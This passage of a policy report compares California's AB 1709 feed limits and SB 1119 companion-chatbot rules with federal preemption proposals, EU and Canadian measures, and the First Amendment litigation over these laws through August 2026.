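The table shows how each kind of clause would affect the two main California laws, assuming the rest of the federal bill matches the House draft.

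| Clause | AB 1709 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Very probably survives | Survives |
| Ceiling | California could require platforms to switch the feed off by default, but couldn't stop a 15-year-old from switching it back on | The AI notice and basic crisis referral survive; the time limits, risk assessments and audits don't |
| "Relates to" | Void, because the federal bill also regulates minors' feeds | Mostly or entirely void, even where the federal bill has no matching rule |

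Under a floor clause, courts look for two kinds of conflict. The first arises when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules. Neither California law creates this conflict, because a company can leave a 15-year-old's feed off permanently, and a chatbot that stops after one hour will never reach the federal break reminder at three hours.

The second kind is a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, and AB 1709 is slightly vulnerable to that challenge. The Congressional Research Service says a state law may survive if, for example, it gives parents more control than federal law requires, but AB 1709 takes a choice away from parents and teenagers. A company could argue that Congress wanted families to decide about feeds, and that a ban on recommendations isn't "greater protection". EFF, the digital rights group, already makes a version of that last argument.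 It would probably fail, because Pallone told the House that the clause was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, and a ban is stronger than a default setting by any ordinary measure.

A broad clause in the App Store Accountability Act might void the Digital Age Assurance Act. AB 1709 and SB 1119 would formally remain in force, but without the Digital Age Assurance Act's age signals, companies would have to rely on the age checks in SB 976.

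### The White House and state AI laws

President Donald Trump's administration has spent more effort on blocking state AI laws than on children's bills. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he told officials to draft legislation that would replace state AI laws with a national framework.

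Under the order, the draft legislation is not supposed to preempt state laws that protect children. The order contains no matching exemption for the task force's lawsuits, so it doesn't rule out a federal challenge to SB 1119. An executive order can't void a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or already preempted.

By June 2026 the White House was offering to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital replicas of people, if Congress passed a law blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan suggested in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the House compromise was expected to have White House support, possibly in exchange for later support for blocking state AI laws.

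Congress could thus pass a children's bill that lets states set stricter rules, then override some of those rules through another bill. SB 1119 and SB 867, the toy moratorium, are plainly AI laws, so their fate would depend on how that second bill worded any exemption for child safety. An exemption for "child safety laws" would probably protect them. One limited to general laws that happen to protect children might not, since both single out AI products. AB 1709 looks safer but not entirely safe, because the 2025 moratorium also covered "automated decision systems", and a company might have argued that a recommendation algorithm is one.

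### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from user engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they don't allege that any company broke the law or require changes to any product.

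The FTC can also act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, but under that general power it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. The KIDS Act would let it do so when a company breaches the duties the Act creates. State attorneys general could also enforce the Act after notifying the FTC, which could then intervene. California's Attorney General could therefore enforce the Act in federal court, in addition to the state's own rules.

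### One national rule or many

The case for a single rule is mainly about compliance. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She warned that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and still fail to protect children. She favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms over age verification and blanket bans. CCIA objected to New York's chatbot bill on similar grounds.

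The KIDS Act wouldn't give companies the single national standard they want, and the law firm Pillsbury advised them not to assume that it would. A company that must already build separate versions for California, Minnesota and New York would still have to build all three.

A group of 44 attorneys general objected to the earlier House text because it would broadly preempt state consumer protection and privacy laws, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. NCOSE's *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026), a statement from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, argued that the bill would restrict states' ability to protect children. The June compromise addressed much of this criticism. Pallone called the new version "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still pass laws with a duty of care.

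Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued at a briefing organised by the same group that the bill would shield companies from lawsuits over harms to children. The clause preserving state tort law makes that less likely. But a company could still tell a jury that it had followed the federal rules on "reasonable policies", and that would persuade some jurors.

The states' record is the better argument for letting their laws stand. Since the Senate's 91–3 vote in 2024, California has restricted feeds, regulated chatbots twice and rewritten its design code after losing in court, while Congress has not yet enacted KOSA. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as stepping into a vacuum. But they have acted unevenly. By July 2026, 29 states had no law on minors' use of social media, and a federal floor would help children there without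 weakening California's protections.

Civil liberties groups object to both the federal and the state rules. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said that the House bill would let officials "reshape the internet as we know it". EFF's Joe Mullin, in an article republished by Techdirt, argued that the bill would push services to check everyone's age, although its KOSA section states that it does not require this. His argument is weaker in California, where phones will report users' age brackets from January. In states without such signals, a company that "should have known" a user's age has few ways to find out other than asking for proof or estimating it from the user's face or behaviour.

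## How do the European Union and Canada compare?

The European Union (EU) and Canada are both considering tighter limits on social media accounts than California's, but neither has adopted them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed its limits on 17 September 2026, a week after Newsom signed the California package. They would keep under-13s off social media and let 13- and 14-year-olds use it only through a parent. A Canadian bill from June would bar everyone under 16. The EU law already in force is broader than AB 1709 but much vaguer. Neither the EU nor Canada yet regulates companion chatbots as closely as SB 1119 will.

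| Measure | What it does for children | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Sets a general duty to protect minors and bans advertising that profiles them | In force since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Bans AI that manipulates people or exploits a child's age, if serious harm is likely | This part in force since February 2025 |
| EU age verification app | Lets users prove their age without showing a platform their identity document | Unveiled in April 2026 |
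| EU KIDS Act | Sets minimum ages for social media, and design rules for platforms and chatbots | Proposed 17 September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Bans manipulative design and restricts addictive features | Proposed 11 November 2026 |
| France | Bans social media for under-15s | Passed, with enforcement due from September 2026 |
| Denmark, Spain, Greece | Limits of 15, 16 and 15 | Announced by governments; apparently not in force |
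| Canada, Bill C-63 (Online Harms Act) | Set duties for platforms, with no minimum age | Died in January 2025 |
| Canada, Bill C-34 (Digital Safety Act) | Blocks under-16s from social media and regulates chatbot companies | Introduced 10 June 2026; apparently not passed |

### What platforms in the EU must already do

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that minors can use to take proportionate measures to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. Only micro and small companies are exempt. Article 28 doesn't name specific design features, so a platform and a regulator can disagree about whether a 14-year-old should get autoplay.

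The rule on advertising is more definite, and bars platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. A platform can put an advertisement for running shoes next to a video about running, but it can't choose the advertisement because a 15-year-old's viewing history suggests that she runs. The ban applies once the platform is reasonably certain that she is a minor, and the DSA doesn't require it to collect extra data to find out, so a girl who entered a false birth date may still see targeted advertisements. California's package has no equally direct ban for social media, although AB 2246 restricts profiles of children by default.

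In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28. They advise platforms to make minors' accounts private by default, adjust recommendations to reduce exposure to harmful content, and switch off features that can contribute to excessive use. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said the guidelines also cover some AI features, loot boxes (paid random rewards in games) and tools for guardians. It planned to evaluate the guidelines in 2026.

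The guidelines are advisory, and a platform can try to show that it complies with Article 28 in another way. They also mostly concern default settings. A platform may well have followed them even if a 14-year-old in the EU turns autoplay back on, a choice that AB 1709 does not give 14-year-olds in California.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" to minors, undergo a yearly independent audit, and offer every user, including adults, a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. AB 1709 requires no risk assessment or audit.

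The Commission supervises these platforms itself. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a rewards programme that gave users points for watching videos, after the Commission raised concerns about addiction. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that the main TikTok app's endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and recommendation system broke the DSA. In April it made a preliminary finding that Meta had also broken the DSA, by failing to assess and reduce the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. It has also opened proceedings against Snapchat over the protection of minors.

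A company can still reply to a preliminary finding or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. But the TikTok case covers endless scrolling and notifications, which AB 1709 allows. If the Commission wins, TikTok may also have to change the app for adults, because the duty to reduce systemic risks isn't limited to children.

### The proposed minimum age

EU law currently sets no minimum age for social media. *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* (Scott, 2026) quotes a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal in which the Commission acknowledged this gap. The EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") would set a minimum age. It is unrelated to the KIDS Act in the US Congress.

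The table compares what children of four ages could have under each set of rules.

| Age | California, from January 2027 | EU KIDS Act, proposed | Canada's Bill C-34, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Account without addictive features, if the platform's own terms allow one | No account, except guardian-controlled access to some children's video services | Blocked |
| 14 | Account without addictive features | "Mini account" through a parent, with limited contacts and one hour a day | Blocked |
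| 15 | Account without addictive features | Own account without a parent's permission, under the design rules | Blocked |
| 17 | Personalised feed only if a parent consents | Same as at 15 | Past the age limit |

For a 14-year-old, the EU proposal is stricter than California's law, because she would need a parent to set up the account and would have to stop after an hour. The two are harder to compare for a 15-year-old, because under the EU proposal she could have her own account, and the answer depends on what the platform could put in it.

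The design rules would protect everyone under 18. According to Galissaire, companies couldn't design or run platforms in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The proposal's examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly. Snapchat's streaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have sent each other pictures, seem to fit the last description. AB 1709 covers only autoplay and personalised feeds, and only for under-16s.

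On personalised feeds, however, the EU proposal looks weaker. It would ban "profiling-based recommender feeds" that drag minors into "rabbit holes" of harmful content, and would require "safe recommender" systems that minors can reset or control, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Requiring safe recommendations implies that some would still be allowed, so a 15-year-old in Madrid could probably keep a feed based on what she likes, while one in Los Angeles couldn't.

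The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to very large platforms. They would have to show that their services are safe for children and submit compliance plans for independent auditing before introducing relevant services or features, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). In California, a prosecutor has to prove that the platform broke the law. The Commission also promised to finish investigations under the KIDS Act within 90 days, which would be much faster than under the DSA, where cases have run for years.

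### Proving a user's age

The KIDS Act would require platforms to verify the age of anyone opening a new account. They could estimate the ages of existing account holders, for instance from when the account was created or from credit card information. Unless a platform had established that a user was over 18, it would have to give that user the protections for minors, much as SB 1119 requires of chatbot companies.

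The European Commission's own age verification app is meant to make these checks less intrusive. A user proves her age to the app once, and the app shares with a website only whether she is old enough. It doesn't store identity documents or biometric data. A separate certification scheme sets criteria for companies that provide proof of age, and the Commission plans to publish a list of those that meet its privacy and security standards. Accounts differ on whether the KIDS Act would make the app compulsory. Smalley reported that online services and app stores would have to deploy it, while Xinhua reported that they would need some form of age assurance and could use the app.

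European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected that adults would need identity documents and a smartphone to open an account. This objection is stronger in Europe than in California, where the first check relies on an age that someone types into a phone. EDRi's Simeon de Brouwer also argued that Greta Thunberg couldn't have started a global climate campaign without access to online services. But Thunberg was 15 when she began her school strike, and the proposal would let 15-year-olds open accounts without anyone's permission, so her case is a better argument against Canada's bill.

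The technology trade group CCIA Europe complained that the Commission had left the technical, security and accreditation standards for later. Mitchell Rutledge, its policy manager, said Europeans had to trust a system "before anyone knows how it's actually going to be built". California has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the rules for SB 976's age checks still aren't final.

The KIDS Act needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The European Commission has also invited public comments (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). Smalley thought the proposal had a significant chance of passing because many governments support age limits. Parliament may want a stricter version. In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents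 agree.

### France, Denmark, Spain and Greece

Some EU countries have already acted. In 2026, France became the first to ban social media for under-15s, and enforcement is due to begin in September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. A 2023 French law had required parental consent for under-15s, but the Commission raised objections under EU law and it never took effect.

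The other three governments have announced limits but don't appear to have put them into force. Denmark's government reached a political agreement in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, though parents could allow access from 13. In February 2026, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a limit of 16. In April, Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, announced a limit of 15 that would start on 1 January 2027, the same day as AB 1709.

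An EU country's age limit is also harder to enforce than a Californian one. The country can set the minimum age, but EU law restricts the duties it can place on a company based in another member state, and the Commission supervises the largest platforms. TikTok and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. France therefore depends partly on the Commission and the Irish authorities to enforce its ban, whereas California's Attorney General can sue Meta in a California court.

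The KIDS Act could also weaken the stricter national plans. Before the Commission published the proposal, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, left open the possibility that countries could set higher minimum ages. But the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes its purpose as "providing one age across the European Union" and harmonising differing national rules. If the final text allows no exceptions, Spain may have to let 15-year-olds have accounts.

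### The Digital Fairness Act

The second big proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, is a consumer law that would protect adults too. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations on digital fairness, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported that it would ban loot boxes for minors and let users turn off addictive features. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) put the maximum fine for cross-border abuses at 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

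An off switch would add little for a child under 16 in California, since AB 1709 already turns the features off. The California package does nothing for a 30-year-old who wants to stop scrolling, so an off switch would matter more to that person.

In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) noted that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. California has defined an addictive feed in statute since 2024. The European term is broader, but companies may find it harder to know what it covers. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) thought the proposed Digital Fairness Act turned many valuable ideas into legal language but still needed work on its scope and coherence. Parliament and the Council haven't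 yet taken positions on it.

### Which EU rules reach a companion chatbot?

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but it reaches a child's companion chatbot only at the edges. Three parts matter:

- Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
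- From the same date, it has prohibited systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, again if they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely.
- Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 for this duty.

The EU has since been revising how the Act takes effect, through the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would mainly have delayed the rules on high-risk systems, and it did not change the date for this notice. The Act doesn't list companion chatbots as a high-risk use in themselves, so those rules would seldom apply to them.

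Suppose a 13-year-old in Athens talks to a companion app every night. It tells her that it missed her, remembers that she was lonely yesterday, and asks her to come back tomorrow. Each message is harmless by itself. To use Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulator would have to show that the company's system distorted her behaviour and made significant harm likely, which would be difficult until serious harm had occurred. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) used a similar example and concluded that legislators hadn't designed the Act with such relationships in mind.

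The DSA doesn't clearly fill the gap. In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote that stand-alone chatbots were in a "regulatory grey zone" under the DSA as of September 2025. A chatbot built into Instagram falls within the DSA because Instagram does. A separate app where users don't post publicly is harder to classify as an online platform. In a May 2026 presentation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, was still asking the EU to clarify that the law covers all chatbots (CCDH, 2026).

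Regulators have had more success with privacy law. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check. Italy also passed an AI law that year that requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. That requirement is stricter than SB 1119, which leaves a chatbot on unless a parent turns it off.

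The KIDS Act would come much closer to SB 1119, and on some points go past it.

| | SB 1119 | AI Act | KIDS Act, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Reasonable measures against it | Covered only if significant harm is likely | Companies must avoid designs likely to create it |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off by default under 16; allowed with safeguards at 16 and 17 | No specific rule | Off by default for all minors, except for safety |
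| Children's access | On unless a parent turns it off | No specific rule | Under-13s need parental tools to get access |
| Risk assessment | Before release | None specific to companions | Before release, with monitoring afterwards |
| Daily time limit | Two hours by default | None | None reported |
| Crisis protocol for suicide | Required | None | None reported |

Unlike SB 1119, the AI Act also doesn't require independent audits, age checks or parental controls for a companion chatbot.

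According to Roeingh's account of the text, the KIDS Act would bar companies that build a chatbot into a social network, video platform or game from activating it automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it. That is narrower than what Xinhua and Smalley reported, which was that chatbots would be off by default for minors. The rule would be much like New York's Safe by Design Act, though a 16-year-old who downloads a separate companion app has already chosen to turn it on.

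The rule on emotional dependence will also be hard to apply. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. But Roeingh pointed out that the proposal doesn't ban emotional engagement. A company would therefore have to predict when a child's attachment would turn into dependency. SB 1119's list of 14 behaviours is clumsier but easier to test, because a company can check whether its chatbot claims to have feelings more easily than it can check how three months of pleasant conversation will affect a 10-year-old.

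Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questioned why the proposal bans under-13s from social media accounts but lets them use AI companions under parental control. In a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 40% of those aged 11 or 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Among users of that age, 14% confided in it. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to adjust its settings, which is a weakness of both the EU proposal and SB 1119.

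Families in the EU may soon have another remedy. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defective product. They have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. California's AB 2 covers only social media and requires proof of carelessness, but it allows much larger awards.

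### Canada's failed bill and its new one

Canada has no federal law like the DSA, but its privacy law applies to children's data. In 2025, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that TikTok had collected sensitive information from large numbers of Canadian children. TikTok agreed to improve its age checks, though the federal commissioner couldn't fine it.

Canada's government first tried to go further with Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, in February 2024. The bill would have required social media companies to act responsibly, add design features that protect children, and remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent within 24 hours. A new commission could have imposed penalties of up to 6% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater.

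Most of the controversy concerned other parts of the bill, which would have raised penalties for hate crimes and let people bring complaints about online hate speech to a human rights tribunal. Critics saw these measures as a threat to free expression. In December 2024 the government said it would split the bill in two, but Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended every government bill it hadn't passed. The children's provisions failed partly because ministers had put them in the same bill as much more divisive measures. AB 1709 didn't face that risk because California put its 13 measures into separate bills.

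On 10 June 2026 the Liberal government introduced Bill C-34 (Heart FM, *Online Harms Legislation Tabled in Ottawa*). The bill would create a new regulator and force platforms to block under-16s (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*). It would also regulate the companies behind AI chatbots, which C-63 hadn't clearly covered. Stan (2026), in *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*, judged that the bill, called the Digital Safety Act, went further than Australia's ban but that enforcement would be the hard part. The government introduced an AI strategy and a long-awaited privacy bill at about the same time (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

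Canada's ban may turn out narrower than it sounds. Officials want to use it to push platforms to improve their designs, so that children might eventually return, according to Global News' *Canada’s social media ban for kids may narrow. Experts say that’s good*. Canada would remove children first and perhaps let them back when the product is safer, while California lets them stay if the company removes the addictive features. A platform that built a good version without those features for California could well offer it to a Canadian regulator as its case for readmission.

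### Tumbler Ridge and the provinces

A mass shooting has shaped the Canadian debate on chatbots. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. CCDH put the number of injured at 25 and reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months before the attack but hadn't alerted the police. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa.

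The question in that case was when a company should report a user who might hurt others. SB 1119 doesn't cover this, because its crisis steps deal only with suicide and self-harm, though the protocols in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to others. A Canadian law that required reports to the police would be stricter than California's on this point, but also more intrusive for the many users who write violent things and never act on them.

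The provinces have mostly made plans so far:

- **British Columbia** has an enacted law, in force since January 2024, under which people can get quick orders to remove intimate images, including digitally altered ones. Announcing further online safety measures that month, Premier David Eby cited Carson Cleland, a 12-year-old who died by suicide after online sexual extortion. The province proposed a law to recover public costs from companies whose products cause harm, then paused it when large platforms agreed to talks.
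- **Quebec** requires a parent's consent before companies collect personal information from children under 14. In 2025 a committee of its legislature recommended the same age for opening a social media account alone. That was advice, not law.
- **Manitoba** may go furthest. Premier Wab Kinew announced in April 2026 that the province would ban both social media and AI chatbots for children.

A chatbot ban in Manitoba would be stricter than anything in the California package if the legislature passed it and the province found a way to enforce it.

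### The six tests

| Test | California, AB 1709 and SB 1119 | EU, Digital Services Act | EU KIDS Act, proposed | Canada, Bill C-34, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | Under 16 for feeds, under 18 for chatbots | Under 18 | Under 15 for account limits, under 18 for design | Under 16 for social media |
| Type of rule | Feature ban; chatbot duties | General duty; ban on profiled advertising | Account limits and design rules | Account ban; chatbot regulation |
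| Can a parent lift it? | Feeds no; chatbot settings yes | No | Only at 13 and 14, for a limited account | No exception reported |
| Age checks | Phone's age signal, then the SB 976 test | Proportionate to the risk | Verification for new accounts, estimates for old ones | Platforms would have to identify under-16s |
| Penalties, and who can sue | Up to $50,000 per child under AB 1709, for prosecutors only; under SB 1119, up to $15,000 per child for each violation, and families can also sue | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover; users can also claim compensation | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Enforcement by a new regulator |
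| Is it in force? | From 1 January 2027, with most chatbot duties in July | Yes | No | No |

Among laws already passed, California's are the strictest on personalised feeds and companion chatbots. The EU is stricter on advertising and has the advantage of a regulator that already supervises the platforms. If the KIDS Act and Bill C-34 passed unchanged, both would be stricter than California about who may have an account.

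### Six per cent of turnover, or $50,000 a child

The DSA caps fines at a share of a company's worldwide turnover, while AB 1709 caps them at an amount per affected child. The table shows how many children would have to be affected for the California maximum to equal the European one.

| Company's yearly turnover | EU maximum at 6% | Children needed at $25,000 (negligent) | Children needed at $50,000 (knowing) |
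|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion, about Meta's in 2025 | $12 billion | 480,000 | 240,000 |
| $1 billion | $60 million | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| $50 million | $3 million | 120 | 60 |

California has roughly 1.5 million residents aged 13 to 15. If a company of Meta's size negligently gave a third of them the banned feed, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 billion, slightly more than the EU could impose. For smaller companies, California's maximum is much harsher than the EU's. An app with an annual turnover of $50 million could in theory owe more than that for giving 2,001 children the feed, though a court has to take the company's size into account.

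The AI Act has a higher ceiling still, at 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, or $14 billion for a company of Meta's size.

Actual fines have been far smaller than the DSA allows. The Commission's first fine under the act, against the social network X in December 2025, was €120 million and did not concern children. So far, American lawsuits have cost platforms more than European regulators have. Meta's settlement with the American states, at its reported maximum, is larger than the largest fine the DSA allows for a company with $200 billion in turnover.

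### Does anyone cite California?

California cited Europe as an example, but there is little sign that Europe has cited California. In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented AB 1709 as adding California to "the growing list of jurisdictions" acting to keep young teenagers off social media. The committee discussed Australia at length and named France, Denmark, Spain, Germany and Greece among the countries that had passed or were considering age limits. Legislators later dropped the proposed account ban, so California did not join the list.

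The Commission justified its proposal mainly by the differences between its own member states' rules. Canada's bill drew comparisons with Australia.

The chatbot rules are more alike. Both SB 1119 and the KIDS Act restrict a chatbot's memory by default, with an exception for safety, and require a risk assessment before release. The Commission published its text seven days after Newsom signed SB 1119, too soon to have modelled it on the final law, though its staff could have read earlier drafts. California and the Commission are at least as likely to have been responding to the same products and the same reports of children growing attached to them.

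## Can the California laws survive in court?

AB 1709 will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may not survive in court. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block SB 976, California's 2024 law on parental consent for addictive feeds. He found that the personalised feeds of Meta, TikTok and YouTube weren't those companies' speech. The companies appealed, and in November they sued over AB 1709 too. Nobody appears to have challenged SB 1119 or AB 2 in court yet.

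### The suits against AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok separately sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 4 November, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that all three argue that AB 1709 violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 bars it.

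Meta objects in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", according to Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*. Google argues that the law would hinder YouTube's efforts to give under-16s safe and enriching experiences, and that it would take a choice away from parents. TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. Google attacks the feed ban under both the First Amendment and Section 230, but seems to attack the autoplay ban only under Section 230. Perhaps its lawyers doubt they could persuade a judge that autoplay is a form of expression.

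Google and Meta filed in the Northern District of California. TikTok brought its SB 976 case there and lost in August before Judge Edward Davila. This time it filed in the Central District, which includes Los Angeles, so it will probably get a different judge. Google's case number has the initials of Susan van Keulen, a magistrate judge in San Jose, but the case may not stay with her. Meta's SB 976 suit also began with a magistrate judge before Davila took it over.

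The companies want the courts to block AB 1709 before it takes effect. To get a preliminary injunction, they must show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm a court couldn't later repair, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. By early December there were no reports of a ruling, a hearing date or a formal reply from Bonta. He will most likely use the defence that worked in August.

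Each company seeks protection only for its own services. If all three won, AB 1709 would still apply to Snapchat and Pinterest. Their owners would have to sue separately, but they could cite the rulings.

### When is a feed speech?

The First Amendment protects minors as well as adults. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A court considering AB 1709 would first decide whether the law restricts speech. If it does, the court would choose how demanding a test to apply.

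A law that restricts speech because of what it communicates, such as a ban on showing teenagers videos about dieting, faces strict scrutiny. The state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means, and few laws meet this standard. A law that restricts speech without regard to its content faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important purpose and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Neither test applies to a law that regulates a product's design without restricting anyone's expression.

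The Supreme Court came closest to ruling on feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The majority treated a platform that selects and moderates posts under its own standards much like a newspaper editor. But it declined in a footnote to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether the same reasoning would cover an algorithm that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

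The court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of services the laws covered. The ruling made it much harder to win a facial challenge, which seeks to strike down a law in full, against an internet law. It also gave companies a reason to challenge laws only as applied to themselves.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them and that the checks burden adults only incidentally. California can cite the ruling to defend age checks, but the ruling is less useful for defending the feed ban, because most of what a feed shows a 15-year-old is ordinary speech that she has a right to see.

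### SB 976 in court, 2024 and 2025

The trade group NetChoice brought the first challenge to SB 976. In December 2024, Judge Davila blocked the law's limits on notifications at night and during school hours, and its requirement that companies publish yearly figures on how many minors use their services. He did not block the feed rule, because NetChoice hadn't shown that most or all of the feeds it covered were expressive.

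Davila then briefly paused the law so that NetChoice could appeal. He wrote that the law could "fundamentally reorient social media companies' relationship with their users", according to FindLaw's text. The Ninth Circuit extended the pause until it ruled in September 2025. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) treated the law's provisions differently.

| Provision of SB 976 | Result | Main reason |
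|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalised feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice hadn't provided enough facts about its members' algorithms or the other services covered |
| "Like" counts hidden from minors by default | Blocked | The rule depended on what the platform said about a post, and it failed strict scrutiny |
| Minors' accounts private by default | Not blocked | The rule applied whatever a post said, and it passed intermediate scrutiny |
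| Age checks from 2027 | Not decided | The Attorney General hadn't yet written the rules |

The rule on like counts shows how easily a design rule can become a rule about content. It let platforms show a minor a post, but not how many people had liked it. The judges thought California could instead encourage platforms to offer voluntary filters. The private-account rule faced a less strict legal test because it limits who can see a minor's posts, regardless of their content.

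Nelson described a spectrum for feeds, on which an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial instructions, and probably isn't expressive if it merely gives users what they appear to want. A court needs to know how a platform's algorithm works to place it on that spectrum, so the companies themselves would have to take part. For a facial challenge, NetChoice would also have had to explain how the law applied to thousands of other services, and Nelson mentioned ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb as examples.

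EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* reports that the ruling ended the pause. Two months later, on 13 November 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google each sued. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) compared the feed rule to a law that stops newspaper editors from choosing articles to suit a local market. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that Google argued the rule burdened minors' right to discover content without a parent's permission.

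### The August 2026 order

Davila now had the facts that were missing from NetChoice's case. On 5 August 2026, he denied all three companies' motions for a preliminary injunction (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

Davila first asked what message the feeds conveyed. Each company had described one. YouTube, for instance, said its message was that the user would probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Davila thought they all amounted to "we think you will find this content interesting", and that the companies didn't decide what was interesting. Meta's system, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish watching a video, and combines these estimates into a single ranking score. Davila called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users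 their own perceived interests".

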